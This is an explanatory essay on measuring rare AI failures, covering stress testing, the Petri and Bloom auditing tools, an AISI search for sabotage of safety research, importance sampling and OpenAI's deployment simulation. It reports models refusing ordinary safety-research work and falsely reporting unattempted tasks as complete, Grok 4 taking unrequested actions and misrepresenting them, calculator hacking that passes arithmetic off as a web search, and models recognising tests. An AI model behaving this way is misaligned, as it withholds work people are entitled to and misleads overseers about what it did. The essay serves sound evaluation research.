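The logarithm gives less likely disturbances larger penalties. Two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each carry a total penalty of 4.6 points, whereas one with a probability of 0.001 carries a penalty of 6.9. Adding the logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. If the gap between $R_E$ and −*d* is large enough, the tester therefore looks first for a failure and then for a more likely way of causing one.

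Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see, so their tester controlled the simulation by choosing random seeds. The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew, except for how they responded to the system's instructions. By replaying the same seeds, the tester could return to an earlier moment and try different ones from there. It chose seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on branches that have scored well while still trying neglected ones.

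The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so one began its climb from below the other. In another, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages and all received instructions to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures happened only when a pilot suddenly dived or climbed towards another aircraft. ACAS X could guard against those by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

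The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers started from encounters that were likely to become dangerous and the tester then chose how the pilots flew. Lee and colleagues cite a set of 75 million simulated encounters in which a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 in 2,800.

The same method can compare two versions of a system. The researchers ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the tester when one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A company could run this kind of comparison before replacing a coding agent, since a new version that is better on average may still fail where the old one didn't.

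Beard and Baheri (2022) note in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* that learned searches tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and leave other kinds undiscovered. To counter this, Beard and Baheri lower the reward along a route once the search has settled on it, though they tested this only in a four-by-four grid.

Since 2018, researchers have extended adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Both parts of the reward, closeness to failure and likelihood, are harder to define for language-model agents. When an agent almost deletes a test, testers can't measure the near miss in feet, as they can with aircraft. They also rarely have a good model of how likely a given user, file or error message is.

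### Language models as testers

Testers can have a language model write test situations instead of calculating which ones are plausible. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, assigns three roles to language models. The auditor runs the test, the target is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript.

An audit starts from a seed, a short instruction about what to investigate. One seed is about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses this one-paragraph seed to invent the user, write the target's standing instructions and carry on the conversation. It also makes up the results of any tools the target calls. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.

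*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version of Petri, lists more than 170 seeds and a default limit of 30 turns per audit. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets users change the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic also describes an add-on called Dish, which can run the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

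Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for the previous version. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 seeds on every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it.

Such scores can rank models, but they do not measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. Their absolute size depends on how many seeds give the target a chance to show the behaviour, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". A lower score also may not mean better behaviour. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, opportunities to misbehave appeared later and stood out less. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had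 missed the opportunity.

Going back to try again also makes failures harder to count. If the target refuses twice and complies on the third attempt, the result could count as one failure or as one failure in three attempts. For this reason, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) disabled the ability to go back when measuring the effects of more realistic audits.

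Bloom is a companion tool for measuring one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios to test for it, then measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) published results on four behaviours for 16 models and found that the judge's scores correlated strongly with their own labels. According to Meridian Labs, the current version runs on Petri's software and includes 20 ready-made behaviours. Bloom's rates apply only to the scenarios it generates, which may be much more likely to elicit the behaviour than ordinary use.

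### A search for sabotage

AISI used Petri to test whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with the job of changing, improving or monitoring an AI model's behaviour.

The researchers built their scenarios from four factors:

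- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or, for comparison, improving its mathematics
- the activity, such as generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the research concerned the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

A model could sabotage the work by doing it badly, for instance by producing poor training data, so that the other model changed less than intended. Sonnet 4.5 acted as the auditor.

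Petri's auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. To prevent this, Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to its model, and gave the target a similar set of tools and instructions. They ran everyday tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code through this setup. When they asked models to tell the resulting transcripts from real ones, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests when asked, mostly because the stakes were so high.

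The judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of these and found that every one was a false alarm. In most cases the target had done something less than ideal but had given a reasonable justification. The researchers report no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although they can't completely rule out that some of this behaviour was attempted sabotage.

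Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They objected to making models less autonomous, to taking part in their own training, and to changing production systems without human approval. Refusals depended far more on the purpose of the research than on whether the model was working on itself. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help a researcher format the study's scenario descriptions.

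These refusals weaken the result somewhat, because a model that declines a task has less opportunity to sabotage it. When working alone, the two models sometimes reported a task as complete without having attempted it. Souly and colleagues treat this as a form of refusal, because reporting completion was the only way to end the run. But in a real company, these false reports could leave safety work undone.

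### What does it mean to find nothing?

If testers sample situations at random from real use and see no failures, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate. A directed search gives no such limit because it does not sample situations in proportion to how often they occur. When the ACAS X search found no collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether collisions were impossible or the search had missed one.

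The value of a clean result therefore depends on how good the search was. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a specially trained auditor to test coding agents that carry out real actions in a live environment. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR, so a tester who had used only Petri would have thought Haiku much safer. Giving Petri a stronger auditor and ANCHOR's tasks did not raise the score, but the two tools differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that the behavior an auditor brings out can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

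A search also fails if it provokes misbehaviour and the judge misses it. In the AISI study, people checked runs the judge had flagged, which could reveal false alarms but not missed sabotage. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was hard to tune without a confirmed case.

Testers can get around this problem by planting failures and checking whether their methods find them. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models that they had deliberately made to misbehave, and it reliably distinguished these from normal ones. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to test investigator agents, which choose their own questions and tools to find out what is wrong with a target. In one version, Petri runs 106 seeds three times on each model, and the investigator can read the 50 transcripts that the judge rated most worrying or bizarre. However, failures that developers trained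 in on purpose may be easier to find than those that arose by accident.

Even a good search and a good judge may miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. Running the same scenarios more often would not help if none of them made the model that confident. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a key next step is therefore to use methods that actively optimise for finding failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

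## How can the rate of a rare failure be measured?

Suppose the shop's developer watches 300 ordinary runs and the agent never deletes a test. If it deleted tests in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletions would be only about 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it could easily be 0.5%.

More generally, if the failure rate μ is small, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is close to $e^{-\mu n}$, which falls to 0.05 when

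$$\mu n = \ln 20 \approx 3$$

If an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

A reported rate of zero means little without the number of runs behind it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. That result is still consistent with a true rate of one in 930. Interpreting OpenAI's 0% for GPT-6 Astra likewise requires knowing how many times OpenAI ran the test.

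Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. The relative error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/μ runs, where μ is the probability of failure per run. If μ is one in a billion, that is 100 billion runs.

### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 runs

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with two kinds of simulated agent. One controlled a humanoid body and earned reward for staying upright. Each run began from a different standing pose, and the agent failed if the body's head dropped below a set height. The other drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall.

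The researchers tested five agents of each kind. The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 runs. Testing it for 300,000 runs, more than its training took, would have given only a 93% chance of seeing a fall. A tester with 50,000 runs would probably have seen none.

Adaptive stress testing uses how close each run came to failing to guide its search. Uesato and colleagues assumed that a tester learns only whether a run failed, and the agents they tested almost never did. They therefore learned from agents that fail more often. Developers already have such agents, because training produces weaker versions of every agent before the final one.

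While training an agent, the researchers recorded each run's starting situation, how far training had progressed and whether the run failed. For the humanoid, they also recorded how much random noise the training method added to the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest runs, in which the agent failed very often, and trained a neural network on the rest to predict the chance of failure. They then used this network on the finished agent.

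To see why this can work, suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If the earlier versions fail 100 times as often as the finished agent, they provide 100 times as many failures for learning what makes a situation difficult. The predictor's estimate of the finished agent's weakness may be far off, but this does no harm because the tester only needs to know which situations are harder than others.

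The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed. The method would not work if late training introduced a new weakness, such as a loophole that only a skilled agent can exploit. The predictor would then give the relevant situations low scores, and fewer tests would cover them.

To search for a fall, the researchers drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. This took a median of 33 runs. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, whereas random testing would have taken 77 hours on average.

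They also tried simply rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This reduced the median number of runs needed for the humanoid to about 10,000. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others, so rerunning them found no failures.

### From a biased sample to an unbiased rate

The tester found a fall in 33 runs by choosing the most dangerous pose out of every 10,000, so the result does not show how often the humanoid falls. Importance sampling corrects for this kind of choice. The tester runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then weights each failure to cancel the oversampling.

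Let *p*(*x*) be the share of real runs that start in situation *x*, *q*(*x*) the share of test runs that do, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the agent fails there. The tester estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. The average value of this estimate is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \mu$$

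The *q*(*x*) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased no matter which situations the tester favours, as long as every situation that can produce a failure has some chance of being tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies the same identity to language models given random inputs.

Suppose 1% of shops have the misleading "old tests" folder, the agent deletes tests in 1% of its runs there, and it never does so elsewhere. The overall rate is one in 10,000. Seeing 100 failures takes about a million ordinary runs, but only about 10,000 runs in shops with the folder. Each of those failures gets a weight of 0.01, because such shops are 100 times as common in the test as in real use. The estimate is 0.01 × 100/10,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the overall rate.

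In practice, the chance of failure varies between situations, and the tester wants the *q* that makes the estimate vary least from one batch of tests to the next. Since $c_i$ is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the variance of a single weighted result is

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,h(x)}{q(x)} - \mu^2$$

Only the first term depends on *q*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the shares *q*(*x*) add up to 1,

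$$\left(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{h(x)}\right)^2 \le \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,h(x)}{q(x)}$$

The left side does not depend on *q*, so it is the lowest value the first term can have, and the first term reaches it when *q*(*x*) is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$. If the agent fails 4% of the time in one kind of shop and 1% of the time in another that is equally common, the tester should therefore run the first kind twice as often. Running it four times as often would produce too few failures in the second kind, and each one would carry too much weight.

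Nobody knows *h*(*x*), so Uesato and colleagues used their predictor's estimate instead. They drew situations at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This takes little computation because the agent runs only in the situations they kept.

| Median search cost, and runs needed to estimate the rate | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
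| Humanoid: runs to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: runs to estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving: runs to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |

An estimation method counts as successful here if its estimates fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. The researchers obtained the true rates from 20 million ordinary humanoid runs and 5 million driving runs. The predictor made estimation 34 times more efficient for the humanoid and about 14 times more efficient for driving. These gains are much smaller than those for search, because a search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate must include every kind of failure that contributes to the rate.

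The method also helped to choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 runs, and so could not rank them. With the predictor, the researchers selected a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the final version was not the most reliable.

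### When an unbiased estimate is wrong

"Unbiased" means that the estimate is right on average over many batches of tests. A tester usually has only one batch.

Suppose another 1% of shops use an unusual programming language, and the agent also deletes tests in 1% of runs there. The true rate is now two in 10,000. The tester has overlooked these shops, and only one test run in 10,000 takes place in one. About 99 out of 100 batches of 10,000 runs contain no failure from these shops, so the tester reports half the true rate. In the remaining batch, a single failure has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average but usually too low, and the tester cannot detect this from the data.

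Uesato and colleagues reduced this danger by using a humanoid predictor that assigns higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if those find at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it does not help when the overlooked failures are too rare for random testing to find.

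Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to find hidden failures in chat models. Like this predictor, it ranks situations by risk. They used it for search, and its results do not give a failure rate without weights.

### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

A company that releases a language model may care less about the model's average failure rate than about whether any user will find a question that reliably makes it misbehave. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from a small test.

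One method begins with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it, which a record of refusals would not show.

Let $\pi_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large *n*

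$$-\ln(-\ln \pi_n) = a \ln n + b$$

so the transformed probabilities lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten most failure-prone queries in the test and extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, the one-in-10,000 query has a probability of 0.2% and the one-in-100,000 query 1.7%.

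Many low-risk queries can also add up to a large risk. If users send half a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

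The direction of the error matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying its standing instructions. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small test had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a forecast is most useful.

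All of these forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption. The line can also give a wrong forecast when the distribution stays the same. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores don't reflect the trick. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) analyzes the estimator's error and finds that the forecasts are usually too high, but can be too low when the test misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate.

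The researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they have no data at that scale.

### Rare outputs from a single prompt

A language model's output varies even when the prompt stays the same, so a tester can apply importance sampling to the outputs instead of the situations. The tester generates text from an altered model that fails more often, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's failure rate.

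This is harder than choosing dangerous poses because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the original model gives each token 80% of the probability that the altered model gives it, the weight after 50 tokens is about 1/70,000. Small differences between the two models can make a few outputs dominate the estimate.

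*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates unsafe versions of the model under test and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain the model. Their training objective rewards the altered model for moving towards the failure and penalises it for drifting away from the original model. The reward uses a signal that is informative even before any failure occurs, such as the probability of a particular word. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are stable.

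They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a chosen word within 10 to 50 tokens, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even when training was included, plain sampling took more than 800 times as much computation as the method.

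The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold including training, and for the more common combinations the savings were too small to offset the training.

Iterative unalignment relies on its signal covering every important way of failing. To estimate how often a coding agent destroys tests, a tester might reward the altered model for writing the command that deletes a file. The altered model might then rarely produce runs in which the agent overwrites the test instead. The estimate would miss those failures, and the weights of the observed failures could still look stable.

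Reichherzer and colleagues' ALE avoids retraining by using two versions of a model that already exist, from before and after training made a failure rarer. For each next token *u*, they combine the two versions' probabilities:

$$p_\alpha(u) \propto p_{\text{before}}(u)\left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}(u)}{p_{\text{after}}(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting α to −1 gives the safer model and 0 gives the earlier one. Raising α above 0 exaggerates the difference between them until failures become common.

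In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret passwords without its running time revealing anything about them. An output fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The researchers chose this value of α by measuring how far the combined model had moved from the earlier one, which didn't require labelling any outputs.

They then extrapolate back to the safer model. From each failed output's token probabilities, they calculate how much more likely that output would become if α increased slightly. The average of these changes across all failures is the slope of the log failure rate, so a single batch gives both a rate and a slope. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted a line to batches at several levels.

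For rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Each case needed about 1,000 labelled outputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones.

ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps the same slope back to the safer model. Reweighting the same batch does not need this assumption, but it can only count failures that the exaggerated model produces. On one programming task, the safer model failed in ways that the exaggerated model did not reproduce. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, while ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high. On the same task, the exaggerated model reproduced 90% of the earlier version's failures. For that version, reweighting was 32% too high and extrapolation was five times too high. A tester can't know which case applies without counting failures directly, which the method is meant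 to avoid.

### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the cross-entropy method, which changes the questions but not the model. They wrote nine school-mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. The method starts by filling the blanks at random. After each round, it raises the probability of values that appeared in versions the model got wrong, and after ten rounds it uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling. They mix in at least 10% purely random versions, so no failure can have an importance weight above 10.

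This works because the failures cluster. In one problem, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of a Qwen model's failures occurred when the recipe called for a ratio with one cup of water, which the model wrongly converted into teaspoons.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for a majority vote of 16 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but many savings were between one- and fivefold. With a vote of four answers, the saving on that problem almost disappeared because random slips hid the pattern. The method therefore helps little when failures are spread evenly over the inputs.

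Uesato and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for their humanoid because it learns nothing until a failure occurs. Kim and colleagues could use it because their models failed often enough for failures to appear in the first rounds. The title of their paper mentions "five nines" (99.999% reliability), but the precise estimates are mostly for failure rates of 0.01% or more. When a model made no mistakes in a million attempts, the researchers could report only an upper limit on its failure rate of 5.3 in a million, which is the 3/*n* rule at a higher confidence level.

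In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs by repeated editing. They cut an output at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result, favouring outputs closer to the rare behaviour. They then reweight the samples statistically to remove the effect of this preference. Using a tiny model trained on children's stories, they estimated the frequency of hard-to-read text that was far too rare to measure by direct sampling with the same number of tokens.

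The method requires a score that rises gradually as an output approaches the failure. Readability provides such a score, but a yes-or-no event like "the agent deleted a test" does not. The method can also get stuck among similar outputs. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their word events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

The methods differ in how much access they require:

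| Method | What the tester needs | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Runs drawn from real use | Black-box |
| Cross-entropy method | Inputs with adjustable parts | Black-box |
| Repeated editing | The ability to continue a partial output, and a graded score | Black-box |
| Learned failure predictor | Control of the starting situation, and records from training | No weights, but data that developers seldom share |
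| Extreme-value forecast | Probabilities of chosen outputs, or many answers to each query | Grey-box, or black-box at greater cost |
| ALE | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | Grey-box |
| Unsafe versions made by changing activations | The model's internal activations | White-box |
| Iterative unalignment | The weights, and the ability to train them | White-box |

None of the experiments on language models measured an agent's failure rate on a long task. Yang and colleagues' outputs had at most 50 tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues' were short pieces of code. A coding agent's transcript is far longer, so weights that multiply token by token could become unusable. Changing the starting situation avoids this problem, because the weight then depends only on that situation. The shop's developer could use the cross-entropy method to vary the folder names, bug reports and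 instructions, but she would first need a reasonable estimate of how common each variation is in real shops.

She would also need a very accurate judge. Suppose the agent deletes a test in one run out of 100,000 and an automated judge wrongly flags one run in 1,000. A million ordinary runs would produce about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. Some failures can be checked automatically: testers of simulated robots can measure the height of a robot's head, and Reichherzer and colleagues used a program to recognise the insecure comparison. For sabotage or deception, the AISI researchers found that every flagged run they read was a false alarm, so people would have to check each flag before counting it towards a rate.

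## Can failures after release be forecast before it?

The shop's developer would have to guess how common each variation is in real shops. A company whose last model served millions of people has a record of what they asked it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's records to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, and then compared the forecasts with what happened. (Jones and colleagues had checked their extreme-value forecasts only against larger sets of generated queries.)

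The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Testers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, *Y*. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, *X*, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The testers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. A language model grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast, written *r*(*X* → *Y*).
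5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with *X*, which gives the observed rate *r*(*X*).

Because the sample is random, each situation appears about as often as it did in real use, and the testers don't need importance weights. But the last step compares the forecast with the grader's later verdicts, which may be wrong in the same way as its earlier ones. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice the forecast.

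The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

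The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were prohibited content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

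### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relies on these prompts in its published safety reports. The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

Challenging prompts exist for nine categories of prohibited content, which gives 27 cases over the three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero and the prompts therefore gave no direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is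 little better than chance. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which changes will be large.

The forecast rates also tracked the observed ones. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour remain a hundred times more common than others across releases, so repeating an earlier release's rates can also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

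The researchers had registered the claim that the simulation would beat this repetition. To test it, they scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the outcome. If the grader flagged *K* of *N* turns, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test gave the claim no support (p = 0.66).

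Some of the forecasts show why the average came out this way:

| Flagged turns per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

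The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. These two results nearly cancel out in the score, which gives most weight to frequent misbehaviour.

The simulation forecast the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaves about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, while the simulation has some constant bias. Assuming the old rate will hold is hard to beat when little has changed, but it can never warn of a change, and developers run safety tests largely to get such warnings.

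The simulation gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the prompts' estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made those estimates look better.

### The calculator that looked like a search

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. A user may then believe the answer comes from a source when the model has looked nothing up.

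The researchers already knew of this behaviour when they tried their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1. The audit found it in the replies, and they conclude that the audit would have found it before the actual release. The behaviour was absent from the old conversations, which GPT-5 had produced, so the simulation can reveal new behaviours in the candidate model.

The study's largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

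There are two possible sources for an error like this. Users may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2, or the simulation may have treated the model differently from the real product. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}$$

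Only the environment differs within the first ratio on the right, and only the conversations differ within the second. The model is the same within each.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, but do not report checking the repaired simulation in the same way on a new release.

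Changes in what users ask still matter. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from the old model's whole period of use, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

The simulation also regenerates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, so *X* never continues from its own earlier mistakes, and the user never reacts to what *X* wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. That result may hold for chat, where the grader looks for faults in single replies, but may not hold for misbehaviour that builds up over a conversation.

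### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make a forecast from that test misleading. Real conversations should contain few signs of a test, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to label transcripts as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

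| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
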